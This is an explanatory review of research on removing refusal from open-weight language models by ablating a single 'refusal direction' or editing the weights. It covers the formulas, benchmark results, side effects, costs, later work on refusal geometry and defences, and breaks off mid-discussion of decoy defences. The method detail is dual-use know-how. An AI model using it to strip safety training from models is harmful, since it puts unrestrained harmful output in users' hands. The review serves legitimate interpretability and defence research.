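# Andy Arditi and co-authors on removing refusal from open-weight models by editing their weights

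## How removing one direction becomes a change to the weights

Open-weight models, such as those in Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families, are AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. They lag less than a year behind the leading closed models, according to the International AI Safety Report (2025). Much of the restraint in a downloaded chat model comes from safety fine-tuning, a later stage of training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, a behavior researchers call "refusal". A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

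Many jailbreaks are cleverly worded prompts, but people who hold a model's weights have white-box access, meaning they can directly inspect and change what happens inside it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that deleting a single direction from a model's internal activity switched off refusal in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. They could also make the deletion permanent by editing the weights.

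The chat models studied here are transformers, networks that process text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it, and the vector's values at a given moment are called activations. A direction is a vector of length one in the same space. Any activation has a component along that direction, a number that measures how far the activation points that way and can be positive, negative or zero.

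### From a search for a circuit to a direction

The 2024 paper credits Nina Panickssery with first proposing the idea of a refusal direction. In *Red teaming language models via activation engineering* (2023), published under the name Nina Rimsky, she suggested that testers could subtract a "refusal" vector from a model's activations to look for bad behaviour that prompts alone might miss. She also mentored Arditi and Oscar Obeso in a Berkeley research programme, where they studied refusal in the smallest chat version of Llama 2.

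For *Refusal mechanisms* (2023), Arditi and Obeso wrote pairs of requests that differed only in the object, so that one asked how to make something dangerous and the other asked how to make something harmless, such as a pie. They ran the model on both and copied pieces of its internal activity from the harmful run into the harmless one, a technique called activation patching. If the model then refused the harmless request, the copied piece was enough to cause refusal. The outputs of six attention heads (small units that move information between tokens) were nearly enough. When Arditi and Obeso copied those outputs, the model agreed to help but added an odd warning about illegal ingredients. When they doubled them, it refused outright, though its response still reflected that the request was about pie.

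The reverse experiment failed. Arditi told a reader that when he and Obeso disabled the six heads on harmful requests, or replaced their output with output from harmless requests, the model still refused strongly. So the heads could cause refusal, but the model could also refuse without them. In the same study, Arditi and Obeso averaged the difference in the heads' output between harmful and harmless requests and called the result a "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse to explain smoothies, and subtracting it stopped the model from refusing at least one dangerous request.

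The next stage took place in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, under the interpretability researchers Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee. The aim was to find the "refusal circuit", the set of heads and neurons that together carry out refusal. In the forum post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, dated 27 April 2024, Arditi and his colleagues wrote that they found a rough outline of such a circuit but learned little from it. They guessed that fine-tuning may build few new circuits and mostly nudge activations towards regions that already produce the wanted behaviour, which would leave little dedicated refusal machinery to find. They then turned from individual components to features of the residual stream. In a later review of the post, Nanda recalled the project's best-known result as "a fallback idea that Andy came up with".

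The full paper followed on 17 June 2024. Arditi and colleagues presented it at a workshop at ICML and then in the main track of NeurIPS, both large machine learning conferences. By then it had seven authors, including Panickssery and Daniel Paleka.

According to the team's contribution statement, Arditi discovered and validated that ablating (removing) a single direction bypasses refusal, and he came up with the weight edit. The idea that refusal might have a direction was Panickssery's. Arditi and Obeso implemented and ran the experiments. Aaquib Syed ran early tests of which interventions had a causal effect, and Gurnee and Nanda advised.

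### The argument with Hendrycks and Zou

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Andy Zou objected to the post almost at once. They and their colleagues had published *Representation Engineering* (2023) six months earlier. They said that section 6.2 of that paper already contained the result, and that a demonstration in their code repository already bypassed refusal by adding a "harmlessness" direction. They also said that going from strengthening refusal to removing it required only a minus sign. The first version of the April post did not discuss their work as a precedent.

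Arditi apologised for that omission, added a related-work section on 28 April and removed the section that told readers how to cite the post. He disagreed that the two pieces of work were the same. Section 6.2 concerns one model, Vicuna-13B, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions. The direction still classified instructions with over 90% accuracy when jailbreak text got the model to comply, so Arditi thought it tracked harmfulness rather than refusal. Zou and his colleagues had also amplified the direction instead of removing it, which raised the refusal rate under one automated attack from 16% to 83%. Arditi had not known of the demonstration, which covered a single prompt on a single model. Hendrycks later wrote that fair coverage in the eventual paper would settle the matter.

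Hendrycks and Zou had a strong case for credit on the tools, since *Representation Engineering* lists the projection formula that Arditi used among its standard operations. The subsection before the disputed one even describes a jailbreak of sorts, in which adding a "happiness" direction made a Llama 2 chat model comply with all of the harmful instructions, when it had previously complied with none. But that direction represented happiness rather than refusal, and it made the answers gushing. Neither this experiment nor the one in the disputed subsection removes refusal while leaving the rest of the model much as it was. The two groups also changed the weights differently. Zou and his colleagues trained small add-on matrices towards a target, while Arditi computed the new weights directly. Arditi's claim to the application and to the weight edit therefore looks sound. He did not claim to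 have invented steering by directions, which the earlier paper had already done.

### The difference of two averages

To find the direction, Arditi and his colleagues ran a model on a set of harmful requests, recorded the residual stream at the end of each request, just before the reply begins, and took the average. They did the same for harmless requests. The candidate direction is the first average minus the second:

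r = (average on harmful requests) − (average on harmless requests)

Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. Features that the two sets of requests share, such as being in English or being phrased as instructions, largely cancel in the subtraction, leaving the average difference between the sets. That difference may include the decision to refuse, but it may also include the presence of a dangerous topic, and the subtraction cannot separate the two.

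The calculation yields a different candidate direction at each layer, so the researchers tested the candidates on harmful requests they had set aside and kept the one that worked best. They therefore chose the direction for the effect of removing it, not for how well it described the data.

Two tests support the claim that r̂ controls refusal. The first removes the direction, which should stop the model from refusing harmful requests if refusal depends on it. The second adds the direction, which should make the model refuse harmless requests if the direction is enough to produce refusal. The six heads of 2023 had passed only the second test. The direction passed both in all the models, though success rates varied. In one example from *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Gemma 7B was asked for five books about machine learning. With the direction added, it replied that such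 a list would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

Removing refusal is the more significant half of the result, because it was harder to achieve and had failed with the attention heads. Making a model refuse more is fairly easy. Arditi and his colleagues called that half unsurprising, since Zou's team had already increased Vicuna-13B's refusals of harmless prompts by adding a harmfulness direction. It still adds some support, because in the April experiments Arditi's team chose the direction only for its ability to bypass refusal, and the same direction also caused refusal.

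Arditi and co-authors added the direction at one layer but removed it at all of them. One reason is that an added vector stays in the residual stream and travels forward to later layers, whereas a removed component can come back as soon as a later layer writes it again. Arditi mentioned that removing the direction within a limited stretch of layers also worked, but that removing it everywhere was cleaner. Removing it everywhere also makes the weight edit possible.

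### Ablation, and why not subtraction

Directional ablation replaces each activation x with

x' = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

The dot product r̂ᵀx is a number that measures how far the activation x points along the direction r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂. The formula subtracts this part from x and leaves the part at right angles to r̂ unchanged.

Two dimensions are enough to see it work. Let r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (2, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The part of x along r̂ is therefore 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and

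x' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The dot product of the new vector with r̂ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the new vector has no component along r̂, and ablating r̂ a second time would change nothing.

The obvious alternative is to subtract a fixed vector from every activation, as Panickssery had proposed and as Arditi and Obeso had done in 2023. Suppose (2, 1) comes from a harmful request, and subtract the fixed vector (1.2, 1.6). The result is (0.8, −0.6), exactly as before. Now take a harmless request whose activation was (0.8, −0.6) to begin with. Ablation leaves it untouched, because it has no component to remove. Subtraction turns it into (−0.4, −2.2), with a component of −2 along r̂, as far out on the negative side as the harmful request was on the positive side. The model may never have met such a value in training. (Real harmless requests do not sit at exactly zero, so ablation moves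 them somewhat too.)

In the April discussion, Arditi reported that in informal trials, subtraction had not consistently bypassed refusal while keeping the output coherent. Panickssery and her co-authors had run into a similar difficulty. Steering changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions but did not get it past refusal in free text. In the paper's more careful comparison, however, Arditi and colleagues found that subtracting the direction bypassed refusal about as well as ablating it did, but disturbed the model more on harmless inputs, as the toy example would lead one to expect.

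Arditi also offered a looser explanation, though he said he did not know whether it was right. Some features seem to come in degrees. Sentiment, for example, ranges from very bad to very good, and pushing a model either way along a sentiment direction has a sensible effect. Other features seem to be either on or off. Adding the direction can turn such a feature on, but there may be no negative amount of it, so turning it off means setting it to zero. He put refusal in this second group. His explanation fits the comparison in the paper, but subtracting a fixed amount would overshoot on harmless inputs even if refusal came in degrees.

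### The same operation in the weights

The ablation described so far happens while the model runs, so it needs extra code that intervenes each time a component writes to the residual stream. Arditi and co-authors then noticed that editing the weights can achieve the same result without that code.

Each component that writes to the stream does so through a matrix W. It works out some internal vector t, multiplies it to get Wt, and adds the result to the stream. Weight orthogonalization replaces every such matrix with

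W' = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

This is the ablation formula applied to a matrix instead of an activation. Each column of W is a vector in the space of the residual stream, and the formula removes its component along r̂. The output Wt is a weighted sum of the columns, so once no column has a component along r̂, the output can't have one either, whatever t is. "Orthogonalization" here means making the columns orthogonal to r̂, which does not make W an orthogonal matrix in the mathematical sense.

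The proof that the edited model behaves exactly like the ablated one follows the stream from one write to the next. Suppose that at some point both models hold the same activation x, with no component along r̂, so that r̂r̂ᵀx = 0. The next component reads x and computes the same t in both. In the ablated model it adds Wt, and ablation then cleans up the sum:

(x + Wt) − r̂r̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + Wt − r̂r̂ᵀWt = x + (W − r̂r̂ᵀW)t = x + W't

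The term r̂r̂ᵀx is zero, so it drops out, leaving what the edited model computes without any clean-up. Both models now have the same new activation, again with no component along r̂, and the argument repeats at the next write. It also holds at the start, because the matrix that turns tokens into their first vectors is also edited. Any constant terms that a component adds must be edited in the same way. The two models then give the same output for every input, up to rounding error.

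We can check this with the earlier numbers. Let W have the columns (2, 1) and (0, 5). The first becomes (0.8, −0.6), as before. The second has a dot product of 4 with r̂, so it loses (2.4, 3.2) and becomes (−2.4, 1.8). Now let t = (1, 1), which adds the two columns together. The original matrix gives (2, 6), and ablating that output subtracts 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8), leaving (−1.6, 1.2). The edited matrix gives (0.8, −0.6) + (−2.4, 1.8), which is also (−1.6, 1.2).

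Arditi and colleagues describe this as a rank-one edit. Every column of the matrix they subtract, r̂r̂ᵀW, is a multiple of r̂, so each weight matrix loses one of its thousands of output dimensions. The procedure doesn't train the model on examples of compliance, whereas the known way of undoing safety fine-tuning was to fine-tune the model again on harmful material.

When asked whether the technique was new, Arditi said he was not sure. He thought of it as "just a nice trick to implement the ablation directly in the weights", and said that going from ablation at run time to editing the weights was not a big step. The proof takes only a few lines, but the edit matters in practice because researchers no longer have to intervene while the model runs. The edited model runs in ordinary software at the usual speed, and anyone who copies its weights gets a model with refusal already removed.

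The proof assumes nothing about refusal, so the edited model would still match the ablated one exactly if r̂ were a random unit vector or one related to French grammar. Experiments on 13 models found that removing this particular vector stops refusal. Whether refusal in general depends on one direction is a further question that algebra cannot answer.

The algebra also doesn't show what the vector represents. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and his colleagues said that they used the name "refusal direction" for convenience, and that the vector might represent "harm", "danger", or nothing a person could interpret. This is slightly at odds with his reply to Hendrycks and Zou, which relied on the difference between a direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. Both groups had built their directions from much the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests.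 In Vicuna-13B, Hendrycks and Zou's direction still registered harm when the model complied, so it could not have represented refusal alone. The effect of removing Arditi's vector set it apart.

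## Tests of refusal, capability and cost

Arditi and his colleagues tested ablation on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families (Gemma, Qwen, Yi, Llama 2 and Llama 3). They took their test requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful instructions in ten categories, including fraud, malware, disinformation and physical harm. They compared each model's answers before and after removing the refusal direction.

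### Two scores for each answer

The team gave each answer two scores, as it had in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. For the refusal score, a program searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant" and counted any answer containing one as a refusal. For the safety score, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 used both the request and the answer to label the answer safe or unsafe.

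Either score alone could mislead. If the edit had damaged a model so badly that it produced only gibberish, its output would contain no apologies, and the refusal score would make the jailbreak look perfect. Llama Guard, however, should find nothing harmful in the gibberish. The phrase list can also miss a successful jailbreak when a model begins with a warning and then does exactly what the user asked.

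That second error can be large. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, checked a phrase list against a trained refusal classifier on 900 answers from edited models. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for this kind of weight edit and its later variants.) The share of answers counted as non-refusals was 72.2% with the phrase list and 95.7% with the classifier. Most disagreements involved answers that kept some safety language but still responded to the request. Young's list included single words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which a compliant answer can easily contain, so a list of only stock apologies would probably make this mistake less often.

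Removing the direction reduced refusals and increased unsafe answers in all 13 models. In April, Arditi's team ran the opposite test, adding the direction to make models refuse. They used 128 harmless instructions and only the refusal score, since there was no harmful content to look for.

Neither score measures whether a harmful answer is any good. Llama Guard judges whether a text is something a model should not produce, so it can label instructions unsafe even if they would not work. The same limit applies to the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a jailbreak yields an answer that a classifier judges harmful. It measures whether a model will answer, which is the right thing to measure in a study of refusal, but it gives little indication of how much the answers would help a criminal.

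### What the system prompt does

Arditi and his colleagues compared the weight edit with other jailbreaks on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark built for such comparisons. The other methods all relied on the wording of the prompt. Edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to between 78% and 84% of the requests, about the same rate as attacks that search for a separate prompt for each request, although a single edit covers all requests.

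The Llama 2 results were much weaker. Under HarmBench's rules, each model runs with its default system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's first message. The edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 4% to 23% of requests with that prompt, compared with 61% to 80% without it.

Llama 2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to be safe and avoid harmful or unethical content, while Qwen's does little more than describe the model as a helpful assistant. Most likely, the edited Llama 2 models no longer refused on their own but could still follow a written instruction to refuse.

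This narrows the paper's main claim. According to the abstract of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the method "surgically disables a model's ability to refuse". A model that gives a harmful answer to only 4% of harmful requests when its prompt asks it to be careful has plainly kept some ability to avoid them. What the edit removed was the trained tendency to refuse without being told to. (A failed attack is not always a refusal, since a vague or muddled answer also counts as a failure, but that could hardly explain a gap of 40 points or more between two runs of the same model.)

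Arditi and his colleagues reported results with and without the system prompt, and argued that those without it suit open-weight models better. HarmBench's rule of including the prompt makes sense for a chatbot on a company's website, where the company writes the prompt and an attacker can't change it, but people who run a model on their own computer can write the prompt themselves or leave it out.

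Their argument is right about anyone who sets out to misuse a model, since the system prompt gives little protection against such a person. In an earlier experiment, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, tested the ordinary Llama 2 chat models without changing their weights. The models normally refused almost everything, but they refused only 35% to 55% of the time when the researchers emptied the system prompt and ended each request with the opening words of an agreeable reply. The lower figures for the edited models still matter in one common case, where a business or hobbyist installs an edited model behind a cautious system prompt that the eventual users can't change.

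### How much else changes

The team also ran standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after the edit, since a jailbreak that ruined the model would be of little use. One of these, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects. For the largest model in each of the five families, the MMLU score changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points. Young's runs of the same test had standard errors of about 0.4 points, so a change of 0.1 is noise, while a fall of 1.4 is probably a small but real loss.

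Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and his colleagues pointed out that the test includes questions about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. These are close to the subjects that models learn to decline, so removing refusal could be expected to change the answers. That is plausible, and it would explain why TruthfulQA scores fell in every model while MMLU scores hardly moved. Even so, an edited model is somewhat more likely to give a false answer when asked about a conspiracy theory.

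Arditi and co-authors also warned that every measure of a model's coherence is flawed, so they used several. Later studies support this warning, because the size of the side effects depends heavily on what researchers measure and who made the edit.

#### Arithmetic

Young's paper is the main source for reports that abliteration damages mathematical ability. He compared four public tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For three of the tools and three of the models, he had scores on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems, from before and after the edit.

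| Model | Before | Tool that searches for its settings | Single-pass tool A | Single-pass tool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Yi's arithmetic score fell by 18.8 points after one tool edited the model, but stayed about the same after edits by two other tools. The tool that damaged Yi lowered DeepSeek's score by about 4.5 points and Mistral's by almost nothing. Each figure comes from a single run, but Yi's loss is far too large to be chance. Young suggests that the machinery for refusal and the machinery for mathematics may overlap. The damage may also have come from the way that one tool edited Yi. The results don't show which explanation is right, because Young reports how often Yi still refused only for the tool that did the damage, and the other two may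 have removed less of its refusal.

Young also measured how far that tool had shifted the models' behaviour on 100 harmless prompts, by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the first token of its reply before and after the edit. The measure, called KL divergence, is zero when the probabilities are unchanged, and Young treats anything above 1 as a significant shift. Six of the eight models stayed below 0.4. The other two, Qwen 2.5 7B and StableLM 2 12B, scored above 1.6. After the edit, they also refused more often than the others, rejecting 42 and 54 of 100 harmful requests.

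The shift in first-token probabilities would not have predicted the arithmetic problem. It was larger for Mistral than for Yi (0.317 against 0.248), yet Mistral's GSM8K score barely changed.

#### Judgement under uncertainty

Tests with right answers can miss a change in a model's inclinations. To look for such a change, Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave models a task on which skill hardly helps. Each model played the research director of an investment fund, read a fixed bundle of analysts' briefs and a debate, and predicted whether a share would go up or down. Fafuła tested a Gemma 4 model, a Qwen3 model and an abliterated version of each on 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 decisions.

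The abliterated models bet on a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. Fafuła had registered this prediction before he collected the data. The market rose over the period, but both versions of each model read the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The original models refused none of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit was not revealing opinions that the models had previously refused to give. The extra optimism did not make the models better investors, since none of the four beat simply holding the shares.

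Both edited models wrote longer comments on the weaknesses of their own predictions and used fewer words expressing doubt in them, though Fafuła finalized his list of such words only after the run. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. Fafuła emphasizes that the changes went in opposite directions. The statistics support a difference between the model families, but Gemma's decrease was tiny.

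The optimism result is solid for these two pairs of models, and it suggests that an abliterated model differs from the original in more than its refusals. It is weaker evidence about the 2024 method. One person or group made both edited models and has not fully published the procedure, so something other than removing a direction may have caused part of the shift. The study also covers only one task, in Polish, with the model playing one role.

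Such comparisons easily go wrong, as two of Fafuła's early attempts did. The edited Gemma came with an outdated template for formatting conversations, which garbled its instructions, so he had to discard that run and repeat it. An earlier pilot had seemed to show that abliteration removed all doubt from the model, but the two versions had been compressed by different software, and the finding was not replicated in a clean test.

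After these studies, the claim of "minimal effect on other capabilities" still holds for what Arditi's team tested, mostly knowledge and reasoning in models they had edited themselves. The studies do not show that it holds for every abliterated model or every kind of behaviour.

### What "cheap" means

Arditi and his colleagues estimate that editing a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. The procedure needs no examples of harmful answers and no gradient-based training, which repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to bring the model's output closer to a target.

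The edit is usually compared with the work of Lermen and his colleagues, who had removed refusal from Llama 2 by fine-tuning for less than $200. The $5 figure for the edit isn't directly comparable, because it covers only computing for one model. The $200 was a ceiling on the whole budget for work on three sizes of Llama 2 and another model, Mixtral. That budget included generating the harmful requests and answers used in training as well as renting the GPU.

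The gap in computing costs also closed almost immediately. *Badllama 3* (2024), published a month after Arditi's full paper, put the cost of removing Llama 3 70B's safeguards by fine-tuning at under $2.50. Neither method costs enough to stop anyone. The edit's more lasting advantage is that nobody has to write or generate harmful answers first.

Fine-tuning also had advantages. The 70B model that Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned refused 5 of 520 requests on one benchmark. On a second benchmark, which they wrote themselves, it refused 5 of 783, while the original model refused 744. A person also read the answers to catch refusals that the phrase list had missed. The model's MMLU score went from 62% to 63%, so the weight edit was not the only method that preserved a model's abilities.

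These figures measure refusals, whereas HarmBench measures harmful answers, so they can't be compared directly with Arditi's. Still, Lermen and his colleagues describe emptying the system prompt as a separate experiment, which implies that their main results used a system prompt. If so, fine-tuning overcame the kind of instruction that had kept the edited Llama 2 models' rate of harmful answers to 23% or less.

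The April post had called the edit "even simpler and cheaper" than fine-tuning. In the discussion below it, one reader doubted that anyone who only wanted to remove refusal, and was willing to tune a fine-tuning setup carefully, would choose this technique. Another replied that fine-tuning can be slow and expensive, and asked for evidence that it was better.

Nanda said he would want more benchmarking before claiming with much confidence that the edit used fewer computing resources than fine-tuning, and he did not think it achieved anything qualitatively beyond fine-tuning. He described his answer as speculative because the post had not really covered the comparison. He expected the edit to be the better choice when compute was very limited or when there was too little memory for training, which needs considerably more memory than just running a model. He would count even a new technique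 "a bit worse than fine tuning" as a partial victory, because the project's purpose was to find out whether understanding a model's internals could accomplish something on a real task.

Nanda later cited, as practical evidence, Simon Lermen's use of the weight edit on Llama 3 70B to get data for a red-teaming project (a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses), even though Lermen knew how to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. Nanda acknowledged that Arditi had helped Lermen, so his choice is better evidence of the weight edit's convenience than of which method removes refusal better.

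## What the result says about safety fine-tuning

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and his colleagues took their result as evidence that safety fine-tuning is brittle. They noted that a small edit to the weights nearly eliminates refusal but leaves the model's other abilities mostly intact. Because the edit only removes a direction from the weights, whatever the edited model writes about malware or fraud must come from knowledge it already had. On this reading, safety training left the harmful knowledge in place and added a control that can be removed.

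Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a control over refusal that was already partly there, rather than add a new one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Connor Kissane and others on base models, which have had no chat training. Those models already refused a substantial share of requests, and refusal directions taken from chat models worked on them too.

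The 2024 experiments are good evidence that refusal is easy to remove, but not that it is simple inside the model or that no safety training could do better. Later measurements also found refusal easy to remove. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) attacked six ordinary chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, five of which the 2024 study had not covered, and got harmful answers to between 67% and 91% of harmful requests. Arditi and his colleagues cautioned that larger or proprietary models might behave differently.

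### One direction or many

Removing one direction can disable a behaviour that has many parts, so the success of the edit doesn't show that refusal is simple.

Arditi and colleagues had some evidence from a model they had not altered, Qwen 1.8B. They used a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. Without the string, the model's activations on harmful requests pointed strongly along the refusal direction. With it, they looked much like activations on harmless requests, while a random string of the same length made little difference. The model therefore seems to use the direction in its normal operation, though the test covered one small model and one string.

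Other directions can do the same job. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other vectors that pass Arditi's two tests, by removal and by addition, and whose removal leaves harmless answers alone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole regions of such vectors, which they call "concept cones". A cone starts from a few unit vectors b₁, …, bₙ at right angles to each other and contains every combination

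r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

With two vectors, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter should control refusal. The coefficients λ can't be negative because adding a reversed vector would push the model away from refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. In cones with more dimensions, more of the directions they sampled worked poorly, especially in the smaller models.

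Vectors at right angles could still affect refusal through the same mechanism. Removing v from an activation leaves its component along a perpendicular vector r unchanged, but the next layer takes the altered activation as input and may then add less along r. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either vector reduced the other's presence in later layers. They therefore set a stricter test, in which removing either vector must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several vectors passed it and still reduced refusal clearly more than random vectors did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once stopped more refusals, which suggests that they affect different parts of the process.

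This is good evidence against a unique refusal direction. It is weaker evidence for fully separate mechanisms, because the researchers used the original difference of averages to generate the target answers and refusals. They therefore trained every vector to reproduce the effects of that one direction, and they acknowledge that sharing the same targets may have limited what they found. The extra complexity also doesn't make refusal any safer, since removing a single well-chosen vector from a cone is still enough to disable it.

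Their search also found directions with fewer side effects. With these directions, scores on TruthfulQA, the test of popular falsehoods, fell about 40% less on average than with the difference of averages. So the test's subject matter, which Arditi's team had blamed, probably doesn't fully explain the loss, and some of the loss came from unrelated features mixed into the original direction.

#### Different kinds of refusal

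Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that are incomplete or ask for something they can't do. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were close to perpendicular.

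Yet adding almost any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. The wording of the responses differed. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it is not human, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The models refused nearly everything at the strengths used for the main comparison, so differences between directions would be hard to detect there, but Joad and colleagues report the same trade-off at weaker strengths.

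The directions differed more clearly when they were removed. On a mixed set of requests that the models had refused, removing one category's direction usually undid fewer than a quarter of the refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories undid 70% to 87%. Because the mixture is also a single direction, this result partly supports the 2024 claim, even though it comes from the experiment that most challenges it.

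The direction from general safety requests, the one most like Arditi's, undid only 2% to 14% of refusals in the mixed set, but elsewhere in the paper Joad and colleagues write that removing it made refusals of safety-related requests collapse. The different test sets may explain this discrepancy, but it still makes the poor results for single categories less certain.

Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into simpler features. They found a small core of features shared by all the categories and many more specific to particular topics or styles. Refusal most likely has many parts, with much of it passing through a shared bottleneck that can be blocked using one well-chosen direction.

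#### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi cautioned that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". Later work suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that pushing a model along a harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing its judgement of the request. They add in their overview of the work that a model may refuse an instruction it judges harmless. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and proposes fine-tuning that links the two.

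In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) compared models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In three small models, editing the weights to remove refusal reduced the distance between the two averages by 26% to 38%, leaving most of the difference in place. The edited models may still detect harmful requests but no longer refuse them. If so, safety training taught these models to detect harm but linked detection too weakly to refusal.

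### Training that resists the edit

All 13 models in the 2024 study had gone through their developers' ordinary safety training. The study could therefore show only that existing methods were weak, not that every possible method would be. Several groups have since tried to develop stronger ones.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that many prompt attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction. The team, mostly at Meta, removed that direction during training and taught the model to refuse without it. This made three models more resistant to a wide range of attacks and took much less computing than earlier adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it.

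Retests gave mixed results. Muhamed and colleagues found that the defence cut the attack success rate of directional ablation on Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 4.4%. However, the defended model answered only 60% of harmless requests that look harmful, while the original answered 95%. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained the defence on eight other models. Five of the defended models scored below their undefended versions on a combined measure of harm, answer quality and knowledge. The team used the defence's published settings throughout, which may not have suited every model.

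#### Spreading refusal out

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and all sound alike. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen 2.5 models on 10,000 examples. In 4,289 of these, the response to a harmful request gave a neutral overview of the topic, refused, and explained why. After the weight edit, the fine-tuned models still refused 91% to 97% of harmful requests, while versions without this fine-tuning refused only 14% to 21% after the same edit.

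Before any attack, the defended models scored only about one point lower on MMLU, and their refusals were longer. Editing the weights to remove refusal reduced general ability more in the defended models than in ordinary ones. This loss could itself discourage an attacker.

The experiment leaves some doubt about why the defence worked. Abu Shairah and colleagues compared the defended models with the original chat models, not with models given the same extra training on short refusals, so the extra training may have helped as much as the length of the refusals. The judge also sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an edited model that gave only the neutral overview could have counted as refusing. They tested the defence against only the original type of weight edit.

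Some training intended to make a model more robust can concentrate refusal instead. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that disturbs a model's internal activations during training. After ablation, a Llama 2 7B trained this way refused 17% of harmful requests, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. The difference is within the margin of error, but the training showed no benefit. A version trained with disturbances to its input vectors refused 38%.

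Developers can also try to build in safety during pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on different data. Some versions learned only from text that classifiers had rated safe. Others also learned from unsafe passages rewritten as educational ones, from labels marking harmful content, or from examples of refusals. The version that combined all of these changed least under ablation. A version trained only on safe and rewritten text refused harmful requests most often before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterward.

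The researchers conclude that training only on refusals is the most fragile approach, but none of the versions they specially trained used refusals alone. Adding refusals to the safe and rewritten text reduced the attack's effect. The test was also mild, with 50 harmful requests and the same fixed procedure for every model, and it did not reduce Qwen3's refusals. Muhamed and colleagues later got harmful answers from an undefended Qwen3 8B 91% of the time, so the model trained on the combined data may have kept refusing partly because the attack was weak. This defence also has to be applied during the original training, which makes it far harder to adopt than a round of fine-tuning.

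#### Interfering with the measurement

The two newest defences target the calculation that finds the refusal direction. Muhamed and colleagues planted a decoy, a large signal that appears on harmful requests but lies at right angles to the refusal direction. An attacker who subtracts the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones then finds mostly the decoy. If the real refusal signal contributes 1 to the difference and the decoy contributes 9, the difference has length √(1² + 9²) ≈ 9.06. The cosine of its angle with the refusal direction is 1/9.06 ≈ 0.11, so the attacker's direction is about 84 degrees away from the real one.

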